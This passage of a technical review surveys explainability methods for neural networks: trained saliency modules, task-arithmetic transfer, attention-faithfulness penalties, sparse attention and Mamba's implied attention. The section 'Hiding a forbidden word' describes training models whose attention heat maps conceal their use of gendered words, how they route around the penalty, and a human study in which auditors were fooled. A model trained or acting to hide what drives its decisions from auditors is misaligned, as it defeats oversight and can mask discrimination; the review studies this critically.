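CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the original class a low probability after masking. E is the values on the maps, and V measures how much neighboring values differ. Without the second part, the module could reach a low loss by leaving the whole image visible. The power of 0.3 penalizes faint values heavily. It leaves a value of 1 unchanged but raises 0.01 to 0.25, so switching an area off lowers the loss much more than dimming it. The second part of the loss also covers maps for randomly chosen classes.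 Training needs no labels because the target is the classifier's own prediction.

Ntrougkas and colleagues compared T-TAME with Grad-CAM and several other methods on 2,000 images. One of those methods, RISE, is model-agnostic. It covers random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each area by the classifier's confidence when that area is visible. The table shows two of their measures, and lower is better for both. The first keeps only the half of the pixels that a method ranks highest and records the average percentage drop in the classifier's confidence. The second removes the highest-ranked pixels, fills the gaps in a way that hides their shape, and averages the remaining confidence over removals of 10% to 90%.

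| Measure and network | Grad-CAM | RISE | T-TAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence lost, VGG-16 | 58.7% | 42.4% | 36.5% |
| Confidence lost, ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| Confidence lost, ViT-B-16 | 40.7% | 31.9% | 23.6% |
| Confidence remaining, VGG-16 | 21.4% | 22.8% | 17.7% |
| Confidence remaining, ResNet-50 | 26.0% | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| Confidence remaining, ViT-B-16 | 29.3% | 38.8% | 26.5% |

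T-TAME has the best result in five of the six rows and needs one pass through the network, while RISE needed 4,000 passes for VGG-16 and 8,000 for the other networks. But the first measure is close to what the module was trained to do, which is to keep the classifier confident when it sees only part of the image. The training settings were also chosen using a stricter version of that measure. The second measure is a fairer test, and T-TAME's lead on it is smaller. On ResNet-50, T-TAME hardly differs from Grad-CAM, which requires no training.

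Ntrougkas and colleagues chose the second measure partly because a mask's outline can reveal the class. The same problem could affect T-TAME's training, since the module could lower its loss by drawing an outline that the classifier recognizes, whether or not the pixels inside it mattered in the original image. The smoothness penalty and the coarse grid probably limit this, but the loss doesn't prevent it.

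As a check, they replaced the transformer's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and the map for an example image changed drastically. This is only limited evidence that the maps match the classifier's decisions, because the module takes the network's internal vectors as input, and random vectors would disrupt its maps even if it had learned only to find objects. The tests that remove pixels give better evidence of whether the maps match the decisions.

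The maps can still help people understand mistakes. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a lighthouse as a sundial, and its map for "sundial" highlighted the roof, which looks a little like one. In another case, the dataset wrongly labeled an animal as a dingo. All three networks classified it as a timber wolf, and their maps covered sensible parts of the animal.

Each new classifier needs its own module because the number of channels differs between networks and what each channel responds to depends on training. Someone has to choose the layers, train the module on the classifier's original dataset (1.3 million images for ImageNet) and tune the learning rate, but the loss settings worked for all three networks without changes.

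The best point at which to mask the image differed between networks. Image classifiers usually rescale pixel values using the dataset's average and spread. Masking before this step turns the hidden areas black, while masking afterward turns them the dataset's average color. The convolutional networks did better with black, and the transformer generally did better with the average color. With the wrong choice, the confidence lost by ResNet-50 rose from 27.9% to 73.6%. A developer who attaches T-TAME to an unfamiliar network may therefore get poor maps because of when the masking happens, not because of the module's design.

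### Transferring explanations between vision transformers

Training a module or a new classifier for every task takes a lot of computation, and some methods also need example explanations to learn from. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to train one model to explain its predictions and then transfer that ability to other classifiers.

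Yoshikawa and colleagues start all their classifiers from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP can turn a class name such as "cat" into a vector, and the class score is the product of that vector with the image's classification token. To explain a decision, they multiply the same class vector by each of the 49 patch vectors, which gives every patch a score for every class in the same pass.

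These patch scores look like a class activation map, but they relate differently to the class score. The class score is the average of a class activation map, so the map shows how much each position contributes to it. Here the class score comes from the classification token alone, and the architecture doesn't force the patch scores to add up to it, so they become an explanation of the decision only through training.

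For that training, Yoshikawa and colleagues used Kernel SHAP to make explanations for ImageNet, with 500 altered copies of each image. They then trained CLIP on ImageNet twice, once to classify only and once to classify and reproduce the explanations. Subtracting the parameters of the first model from those of the second gives what they call an explainability vector. For any other classifier trained from the same CLIP model, they compute

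new parameters = classifier's parameters + 0.7 × explainability vector

Task arithmetic edits networks by adding and subtracting differences between sets of parameters. It requires no further training and no explanations for the new task. The tests covered ten datasets, including car models, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. The standard for comparison was Kernel SHAP explanations of classifiers trained on each dataset.

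| Average over ten datasets | Accuracy | Rank correlation with SHAP | Overlap of top ten patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 89.0% | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| With the explainability vector | 88.6% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Trained on explanations for that dataset | 90.9% | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Overlap is the number of patches in both top tens divided by the number in either. Two random choices of ten patches out of 49 would give about 0.12. An overlap of 0.28 is still modest, but Kernel SHAP, the standard for comparison, is noisy. A second run on the same classifier had an overlap of only 0.21 with the first. The trained patch scores may overlap more because learning from many images averages out some of the noise.

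Yoshikawa and colleagues also masked patches and measured the effect on the edited classifier's predictions, because agreement with SHAP doesn't establish that the patches matter to that classifier. Across ten datasets and four measures, the patch scores did at least as well as Kernel SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons and better than random scores in all 40. This is good evidence of faithfulness, especially since they applied SHAP to the edited classifier for this test.

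Much of what transfers is a general pattern that doesn't depend on the image, perhaps a tendency to favor the places where objects usually appear. Another vector, trained on explanations shuffled so that each image was paired with the explanation for a different one, achieved 96% of the improvement in rank correlation and 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important patch. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the improvement does depend on training with explanations of some kind.

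The method requires both classifiers to be vision transformers trained from the same CLIP model, because adding parameters makes sense only if they play the same role in both networks. Both must also use class names for their output layer, so that a change in the number of classes doesn't change the parameters being trained. The method changes the classifier slightly, and larger multiples of the vector reduced accuracy, most noticeably on car models. Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend external methods such as Kernel SHAP for a classifier that must not change.

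They also tried to predict how well a transfer would work before anyone collects explanations for the new task. With ImageNet as the source, their predictions correlated well with the actual improvements on most measures, though there were only ten datasets. The predictions failed for explainability vectors from sources the predictor had not been trained on.

### Matching the explanation method to the model

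It seems reasonable to expect a map to be more faithful when it comes from quantities the network itself uses. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) calls this the native-readout hypothesis and tests it on images of silicon wafers. Each image shows which chips failed, and a classifier sorts the failure patterns into nine classes, such as a scratch or a ring at the edge.

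The researchers trained four kinds of network and paired each with the explanation method they considered most natural. For ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, they chose attention rollout, which uses the network's attention weights directly. They used Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18 with added attention modules. They also used it for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that limits attention to small windows and, like a convolutional network, produces a grid that gets coarser from stage to stage.

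Jia and colleagues measured faithfulness with the same kind of deletion test that Poolpol and colleagues used in their breast MRI study. A lower score is better. They set removed pixels to zero, the value of the background around the wafer, and also tried blurring them. They used RISE as a control because it works the same way on all four networks. The table gives the scores for one trained network of each kind, on 198 wafers.

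| Network and paired method | Paired method | Random order | RISE | Paired method, with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Rollout did far better than Grad-CAM, which was no better than a random order for the two convolutional networks. The ranking was the same in three training runs and on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly. The second check matters because ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier, and a weaker classifier might depend on fewer pixels. The differences between the networks almost disappeared with RISE. Jia and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the explanation methods and not from what the networks learned.

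That conclusion is convincing for these wafers, but it doesn't show that rollout did better because it reads the network's own quantities. ResNet-18 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM on its last grid is the class activation map without the negative values, which is closer to the network's own computation than most explanations are. Grad-CAM more likely did worse because of its low resolution. A standard ResNet-18 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, which reduces a 64-pixel wafer image to a 2 by 2 grid. Swin-Tiny's last grid is the same size. Grad-CAM could therefore rank only four areas, while rollout could rank 256 patches. This would also explain why the ResNet's heat maps put nearly the same blob in the same corner for every class.

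Jia and colleagues treat coarse resolution as part of the distance between a method and a model, and they tried to separate it from the use of gradients by applying Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random order. But ViT-Tiny classifies from its classification token, so the patch vectors leaving its last layer do not affect the class score. Their gradients are zero, which gives Grad-CAM no signal there, and the study's Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny is blank. Grad-CAM can work on a vision transformer if it uses vectors from before the last attention operation. In the T-TAME experiments on ViT-B-16, it identified the most important pixels about as well as Chefer and colleagues' relevance method (29.3% confidence remaining for each).

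RISE had the best scores in the table, so matching the method to the model didn't give the most faithful explanation even here. The test somewhat favors RISE, which finds important areas by setting pixels to zero, as the test does. When Jia and colleagues blurred the removed pixels instead, ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM scored best, and rollout lost its advantage. They suggest that blurring leaves part of a small defect visible, which would penalize a method that marks the defect precisely.

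A repeat of the study used photographs of manufactured objects, such as carpets and metal nuts, which the networks had to classify as good or defective. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the images were larger, at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Network and paired method | Paired method | RISE | Overlap with the actual defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
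| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |

The first two columns are again deletion scores, and the last measures how well the paired method's map covers the defect. This time rollout was the least faithful of the paired methods, and Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks with a grid. Higher resolution may have helped Grad-CAM, since a 256-pixel image gives these networks 64 areas to rank instead of four. RISE may have done badly because a network that detects defects can mistake black patches for them, which would keep the probability of "defective" high whatever the method removes. Finer masks for RISE didn't solve the problem. Jia and colleagues describe this part as exploratory and trained only one network of each kind for it.

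Poolpol and colleagues also found Grad-CAM more faithful than plain rollout on their vision transformer. The rule of using rollout for transformers of this type has therefore clearly succeeded once, on small wafer images with pixels set to zero, and failed twice. On the photographs, rollout was the most plausible of the paired methods because its maps covered the defects best, but it was the worst at identifying the pixels the network relied on.

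## Training attention weights to match, or to hide, what the model uses

T-TAME trains a separate module and leaves the classifier alone. A developer who can retrain the classifier has a more direct option, which is to add a term to the loss that training minimizes:

loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

The penalty can be almost any differentiable function of the attention weights, or of the vectors they multiply, and λ sets how strongly it counts. Many different sets of weights give the same prediction, so training can often reduce the penalty without changing the predictions much. Wiegreffe and Pinter, for example, trained an adversary to move its attention weights away from those of another model. Other penalties are meant to make the weights more faithful or closer to what a person would highlight, or to hide what the model relies on.

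### Making the weights more faithful

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) tried to make an LSTM's vectors less alike by lowering their conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the vectors' mean. On IMDB reviews, an ordinary LSTM had a conicity of 0.69, while vectors with random directions would have 0.08.

Their orthogonal LSTM changes the network itself. At each step it removes the part of the new state ĥₜ that points along m, the sum of the earlier states:

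hₜ = ĥₜ − (ĥₜ·m / m·m) m

If m is (2, 0), a new state of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary network and penalizes conicity, which fell to 0.08 on IMDB. Neither method acts on the attention weights directly. The table shows the accuracy of both methods and of a network that processes each word separately.

| Accuracy (%) | LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Word-level network |
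|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| bAbI 1 (questions that need one fact) | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 42.0 |
| CNN | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 |

The new LSTMs are most useful for question answering, where the word-level network fails. On film reviews they barely outperform it, so a developer could use the simpler network and avoid context mixing.

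Mohankumar and colleagues then repeated Serrano and Smith's erasure test. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM kept its decision until a large fraction of the vectors had been erased, while the new LSTMs changed theirs much sooner. Shuffling the weights also changed the new models' outputs far more. The shuffling result follows almost directly from the training, because an average of dissimilar vectors depends more on the weights. Both tests also concern vectors rather than words, and vectors that point in different directions can each still hold information from the whole review.

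The researchers also tested attention to words by training another network to select as few words as possible from which the classifier could still make its prediction. On IMDB, the selected words made up 22% of the review and got 47% of the attention with the ordinary LSTM, compared with 17% and 76% with the diversity LSTM. On Amazon reviews, their share of attention rose only from 35% to 40%, while their share of the text grew from 16% to 24%, so they got less attention relative to their number with the diversity LSTM.

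Fifteen annotators compared the two models' heat maps and preferred the diversity LSTM's for 72% of Yelp reviews and 62% of SNLI examples. Punctuation probably contributed to this preference, since it received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention on Yelp and only 3.1% of the diversity LSTM's. But the ordinary LSTM's maps may still have been accurate. A recurrent network can store a summary of a sentence in its vector at the period, and a large weight there would then correctly show that the decision depended on that vector.

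Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to keep each vector close to its own word. One method, tying, penalizes the squared distance between each encoded vector hₜ and the word's embedding eₜ:

penalty = (‖h₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖hₙ − eₙ‖²) / n

Another hides 15% of the words and trains the encoder both to predict them and to classify the text. It had a similar effect on most datasets, though it seems an odd way to separate words, since the vector at a hidden position has to get its information from the neighbors. The table shows F1 as a percentage and how much it changed when the researchers shuffled the weights.

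| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Shuffled | Tying | Shuffled | Hidden words | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | −5.0 | 83.5 | −18.0 | 82.8 | −15.6 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | −13.4 | 87.1 | −43.3 | 87.5 | −26.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | −14.1 | 91.4 | −43.2 | 91.5 | −66.0 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | −22.4 | 91.3 | −27.6 | 89.7 | −37.7 |

To find out why the ordinary LSTM depends so little on its attention weights, Tutek and Šnajder applied the output layer to each position's vector separately. On a dataset of news articles, the predicted class received an average probability of 0.89. Nearly every position, even those of neutral words, therefore led to the same prediction, so it hardly mattered which ones received attention. Tying lowered the average to 0.62.

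They also tried adding the embedding to the LSTM's output. On SST this raised the mutual information between a word and its vector from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly more than tying did. But shuffling the weights did about as little damage as in a closely related design that joins the two vectors end to end, where F1 fell by 4.7 points. For shuffling to do more damage, a vector evidently has to hold less about other words as well as more about its own.

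Tutek and Šnajder define faithful attention as attention to the words that a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Their results are better evidence that the weights matter to the prediction than that a large weight identifies the word responsible for it. They call the method "by no means foolproof", and its effect often shrank in preliminary tests with deeper LSTMs. For example, on IMDB with tying, shuffling lowered performance by 43.3 points with one layer and 21.3 with three.

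Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, took almost the opposite approach, treating robustness to changed attention weights, rather than sensitivity to them, as an advantage. During training they nudged the attention scores in the direction that raised the loss fastest, so that the network learned to withstand such changes. A network could have both properties, tolerating small nudges but failing when its attention weights are shuffled. Kitada and Iyatomi call the resulting attention more interpretable because it correlated more strongly with gradients on all ten of their datasets, but Neely and colleagues advised against this kind of standard.

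Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added no penalty. They gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score s that is the same in every context, and multiplied it into the sum:

c = α₁s₁h₁ + … + αₙsₙhₙ

In the simplest version, s is the sum of the entries in the word's embedding, multiplied by a number learned for that word. A second version learns a separate number for each entry, and a third adds a small convolution. In tests with five encoders, including BERT, F1 stayed about the same in most cases.

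They removed the highest-ranked word from each text and checked whether the decision changed. With dot-product attention, removing the word with the highest weight changed 5.4% of decisions without the scaling and 4.3% to 4.8% with it. Removing the word with the highest product of weight and gradient changed 8.2% without the scaling and 11.3% to 12.6% with it. The scaling therefore made the heat map of attention weights slightly worse but improved the ranking by weight times gradient.

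This is because, with a linear output layer, a word now contributes αₜsₜ(θ·hₜ). Part of its importance has moved into the score sₜ, which the gradient includes but the attention weight does not. The score can also be negative, which would reverse the direction of the word's contribution. An explanation based on this design therefore has to show more than the attention weights.

### Sparser weights

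Developers also train models to give most inputs a weight of exactly zero, hoping that a short list of words will be easier to interpret. Sparsemax, one replacement for softmax, chooses the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0.

Meister and colleagues used attention with adjustable sparsity. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and the importance of the input words fell as the weights became sparser. The encoder still mixed information from different words. Meister and colleagues suspect that a model trained to attend to few positions may distribute information differently among its vectors, as trained adversaries seem to do.

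The falling correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlation measure, a form of Kendall's τ, adjusts for ties, but it still can't reach 1 if only one of the two rankings has them. If 10 of 100 words have weights above zero, τ is only 0.44 even when the other ranking puts those ten first in the same order. Some of the decline would therefore occur even if sparse attention picked out the right words. The finding about mixed vectors doesn't have this problem, and it is enough reason not to treat a sparse heat map as more faithful.

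Recent work applies sparsity throughout a transformer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one approach penalizes the number of attention connections while keeping performance at the level of an ordinary model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes such a procedure for already trained models. The procedure preserved the original training loss and concentrated the computation for particular tasks in a few heads and connections.

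A zero is more informative here than in an LSTM, because attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions. If every path from a token to the position the classifier reads contains a zero, the token's contents can't have reached that position. The remaining connections are harder to interpret because their weights don't account for the value vectors or the feed-forward blocks. The paper warns against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

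### Training on what people highlight

Another kind of penalty compares the attention weights α with a target r that people supply. If annotators mark the words that justify a label, r can give those words equal weights that sum to 1, and the penalty can be KL(r ‖ α), which is zero when α equals r. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, mention earlier work that aimed to improve predictions by taking targets from word alignments in translation or from readers' eye movements.

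*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) states that its goal is plausibility. One example shows heat maps for a pair of sentences under penalties of different strengths, beside the words that annotators marked. If the maps resemble the annotations on new texts, the model has learned which words people consider relevant. This can help someone search a long document for the passages that a person would want to check.

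A match between attention weights and human annotations doesn't show that the model decides for the same reasons as the annotators. The loss directly rewards this match, so finding it afterward mainly shows that training succeeded. Suppose the classifier in the simplified encoder from the "what a waste of time" example has wrongly learned that "time" is evidence for a negative review and gives it the number 2, while every other word has 0. The vector at "waste" then has a class score of 0.5, all of which comes from "time". If training moves all the attention to "waste", the heat map matches the annotations perfectly, but the prediction still depends on "time".

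If the encoder processed each word separately, the same penalty would affect the decision, because moving weight away from "time" would remove that word's evidence. The classifier would then have to use evidence from the marked words or lose accuracy. Supervision can therefore make a model use the words that people consider relevant, but only if the design prevents information about other words from reaching the output through them. Researchers still have to remove words and measure how the output changes to confirm that the supervision worked.

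### Hiding a forbidden word

Pruthi and colleagues used a penalty to conceal what a classifier relies on. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he", "she", "Mr." and "Ms.", and added

penalty = −log(1 − A)

where A is the total attention on those words. The penalty is 2.30 when they have 90% of the attention, 0.69 at 50% and 0.01 at 1%. For a model with several heads, Pruthi and colleagues applied it either to the average over heads or to the head with the most forbidden attention, in case an auditor examined the heads one by one.

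In one task, the models had to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Most of the surgeons were men, and Pruthi and colleagues exaggerated the imbalance by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. In another, the models had to predict the person's gender, which the researchers had labeled using the pronouns alone. In a third, they attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review sentence and made every word of the review forbidden, so a model that ignored the forbidden words could only guess the sentiment.

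They tested a network that attends directly to word embeddings, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT. In BERT they blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words, so that only the classification token could read both groups. The table shows accuracy, with the share of attention on forbidden words in parentheses. The BERT results are for the penalty on average attention.

| Task and model | Forbidden words removed | Ordinary training | With the penalty (λ = 1) |
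|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, embeddings | 93.8% | 96.3% (51.4%) | 96.2% (1.3%) |
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (under 0.001%) |
| Gender, embeddings | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
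| Sentiment, embeddings | 48.9% | 70.7% (48.4%) | 48.4% (8.7%) |
| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.6% (under 0.001%) |

The gender task gives the clearest result. The LSTM could not have reached 100% accuracy without the pronouns, yet its heat map shows almost no weight on them. The occupation task is weaker evidence, because accuracy falls by only two or three points without the gendered words. On the sentiment task, the two simpler models could not hide their use of the forbidden words without losing accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues suspect these models had too few parameters to do both.

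Each of the simpler models used the pronouns in a different way. The LSTM passed their information to neighboring positions before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. The embedding network can't pass information between words. It instead made the pronouns' vectors longer to offset their small weights, so setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

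Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based analysis would expose the longer vectors, but not the LSTM's method, because the pronouns' own vectors would show no sign of it. Deleting the pronouns from the text would expose both methods. It is less clear how BERT kept its accuracy. Longer vectors seem unlikely to have made up for such small attention weights, because a transformer layer regularly rescales its vectors.

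Similar penalties worked on models that produce sequences. In a task that swaps neighboring symbols, attention on the correct input symbols fell from 94.5% to 0.03%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. Among models that differed only in their random starting values, some shifted their attention by one or two positions and others put all of it on the first encoded vector, so an auditor can't rely on finding the same pattern in every model.

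### Human studies of heat maps

To test whether such weights deceive people, Pruthi and colleagues showed heat maps from three LSTMs to three graduate students who didn't know about the research. All three LSTMs used gender to predict occupation, with about 96% accuracy.

| Attention weights | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the highlighted words (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
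| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gendered words | 0% | 2.67 |

The adversary's maps also hid the gendered words, but they usually put all the attention on one uninformative word, and the students didn't believe them. The penalty let attention fall on words such as "medicine", which made its maps almost as credible as the originals. Three participants are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, though their answers were nearly unanimous. In an audit, a company could show a regulator real attention weights from its real model and still conceal discrimination.

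Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran a larger study with 180 participants who had no background in computer vision. Participants saw a VGG-16 network's predictions for photographs of birds, with one of eight kinds of explanation or none, and then judged which images the network would classify correctly. Five of the eight kinds were heat maps, none of which came from attention weights, despite the paper's title. The heat map methods were class activation mapping, Grad-CAM, LIME, relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

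Participants who saw heat maps did not judge the network significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Two other methods helped. One reported how much a concept such as stripes mattered, and the other showed how an image would have to change to get a different label. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4. The study did not test whether attention weights are faithful, but it suggests that showing people where the evidence is may not help them predict a model's mistakes, even if the map is accurate.

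### Language models designed for interpretability

Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, claims that training can make attention explain a language model. His method divides a text into blocks of related words and penalizes attention that crosses from one block to another, with a larger penalty for more distant blocks. The penalty grows with depth. In his best version, its strength in layer l of GPT-2, a small language model with layers numbered 0 to 11, is

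λ(l) = (l/11)⁵

The penalty's weight is 0.02 in layer 5, 0.62 in layer 10 and 1 in layer 11. After fine-tuning on a single book, the model had a perplexity of 7.87 with these weights, 7.57 without the penalty and 9.27 with the full penalty in every layer. Diederich argues that "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism" because the attention contributes directly to the prediction.

Diederich's own measurements show that the constraint was weak. On his measure of how closely attention follows the block structure, the model with the best perplexity scored 0.194, compared with 0.119 for the unconstrained model and 0.509 for the one with the full penalty everywhere. Its attention was also almost exactly as spread out as the unconstrained model's. The attention therefore mostly did not follow the blocks that were supposed to make the model readable, though Diederich sees this as useful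 flexibility.

In his example sentence, which begins "The neural network detected suspicious activity", the final layer scored 0.313 under the full penalty, while the first layer scored 0.616 with no penalty. The last token gave 58.4% of its attention to "The neural network", and Diederich concludes that the model based its "final safety decision" mainly on the subject. But that phrase includes the first word of the text, where language models often have an attention sink, so the weight may only mean that the heads contributed little.

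Even if the pattern were strictly enforced, the weights might not show everything the model uses. The early layers can attend anywhere, so by the time the penalty takes effect, the vector at each position may already hold information from every block. Attention weights are part of the computation in any transformer, as they were in the LSTM whose weights concealed its use of the pronouns, but that doesn't make them a complete account of the information that passes through them. Diederich measures only perplexity and the shape of the attention. To test the claim, he would have to remove a highlighted block and check whether the prediction changes. He acknowledges that the method also needs evaluation by people.

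*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter requirements for explanations of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. An explanation must use quantities that take part in the computation, and it must correctly predict what happens when someone changes them. The changes must be of a kind that training prepared the model for. Any descriptions given to people must be accurate, and the explanation must account for a stated share of the output and report the remainder. Attention weights take part in the computation, but the erasure and concealment experiments show that they often fail to predict the effect of a change.

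Steerling-8B explains its outputs without using attention weights. It measures how much an input token matters by replacing the token with a mask and recording the change in the output's score. This is leave-one-out, but the model is trained to fill in masked words, so a mask is a normal input for it. The method therefore avoids the unnatural inputs that affected the tests with black patches on images, though it can still miss a word's importance when the same evidence appears elsewhere in the input.

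A second kind of explanation comes from a module between the transformer and the output layer that represents the text partly through labeled concepts. The score of each possible output is then the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. This resembles the contribution formula for an attention-pooling classifier and has a similar limit. The sum is exact from the concepts to the output, but the transformer that computes the concepts from the words is still as hard to interpret as any other. Madsen and colleagues describe their guarantee as "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

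They also warn that a concept can carry information its label leaves out, such as a concept labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. The model's figure for that concept's contribution would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but a person reading the label would not know that gender had played a part.

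## What the dependence on architecture costs

Attention weights can explain a model's decisions only if the model has an attention layer and its user can read the weights. Many widely used models fail one of these conditions.

### Models without weights to read

Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are common for tabular data such as loan applications. They have no attention layers, and neither do plain convolutional networks or recurrent networks that predict from their last state. Graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms in a molecule, have attention weights only in some designs. Chaszczewicz points out that attention-based explanation can be used on graphs when the model is a graph attention network, whereas gradient maps work for any differentiable model.

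Gradients don't help with trees, because a tree's output changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Methods that only need to run the model still work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, therefore starts from any function that turns features into a number and requires differentiability only where a method needs it.

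Most large language models have attention layers, but a company that sells access through an interface may return only text. Even leave-one-out then takes many runs, because the user has to estimate the model's probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model answers "negative" in 80 of 100 runs, the estimate is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04. Testing every word of a 100-word review with this precision takes 10,100 runs.

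### Why fast attention code discards the weights

Someone who runs a transformer on their own computer may also find no attention weights to read. Fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, never stores the full attention matrix. It processes the key and value vectors in blocks small enough for the processor's fastest memory. For each block, it computes the scores, adds their exponentials to a running total, adds the value vectors multiplied by those exponentials to a running sum, and discards the scores. At the end, it divides the sum of the multiplied value vectors by the total of the exponentials, which gives the same output as ordinary attention.

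With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the first example, the running total is 7.389, then 10.107, then 11.107. The first token's weight is 7.389/11.107. The code can't compute this weight until it has processed the last token, and by then it has discarded the 7.389.

The memory saving is large for long inputs. A text of 100,000 tokens gives each head a matrix of 10 billion weights, which takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such matrices, or about 20 terabytes. A text generator needs only half of that, because its positions can't attend to later ones, but this is still far more than any single processor can hold. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and needs only about 75 megabytes for all its matrices, so memory was hardly a problem when the dispute about attention began.

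But most explanations don't need all the weights. The weights behind one generated token are a single row per head, about 205 megabytes in the long example. A developer can recompute them from that token's queries and the keys, which a text generator normally keeps. Attention rollout is harder because it uses the weights of every position in the lower layers. Code can multiply the matrices one block at a time, starting from the top layer, without storing a whole matrix, but it has to compute all the scores a second time.

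### Implied attention in state-space models

Other designs avoid the large matrix by not using attention. Mamba, a state-space model, processes a sequence while carrying a state of fixed size, much like a recurrent network. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which applies a Mamba image network to biology, describes the lack of ready-made attention matrices as an obstacle to debugging such models and using them in sensitive fields.

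A matrix of this kind is nevertheless implicit in the calculation. For one channel (one entry of the vectors), the layer computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

where xₜ is the input at position t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. A determines how much of the old state survives, B what the new input adds, and C what the output takes from the state. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, wrote out this recurrence from an empty state. The third output is

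y₃ = C₃A₃A₂B₁x₁ + C₃A₃B₂x₂ + C₃B₃x₃

This is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in attention. The implied weight of input j on output t is CₜAₜAₜ₋₁…Aⱼ₊₁Bⱼ.

The simplified encoder for "what a waste of time" was a layer of this type. In reading order, each state was the current word's number plus half the previous state, so A was 0.5 and B and C were 1. The implied weights of the five words at "time" are 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. "Waste" had the number 2, so it contributes 0.5, which is all the evidence in the forward state at "time". Older state-space layers also use the same weights for every text. Mamba computes A, B and C from the input, so it could set A to zero at "of" and erase everything before that word. The weights at "time" would then be 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.

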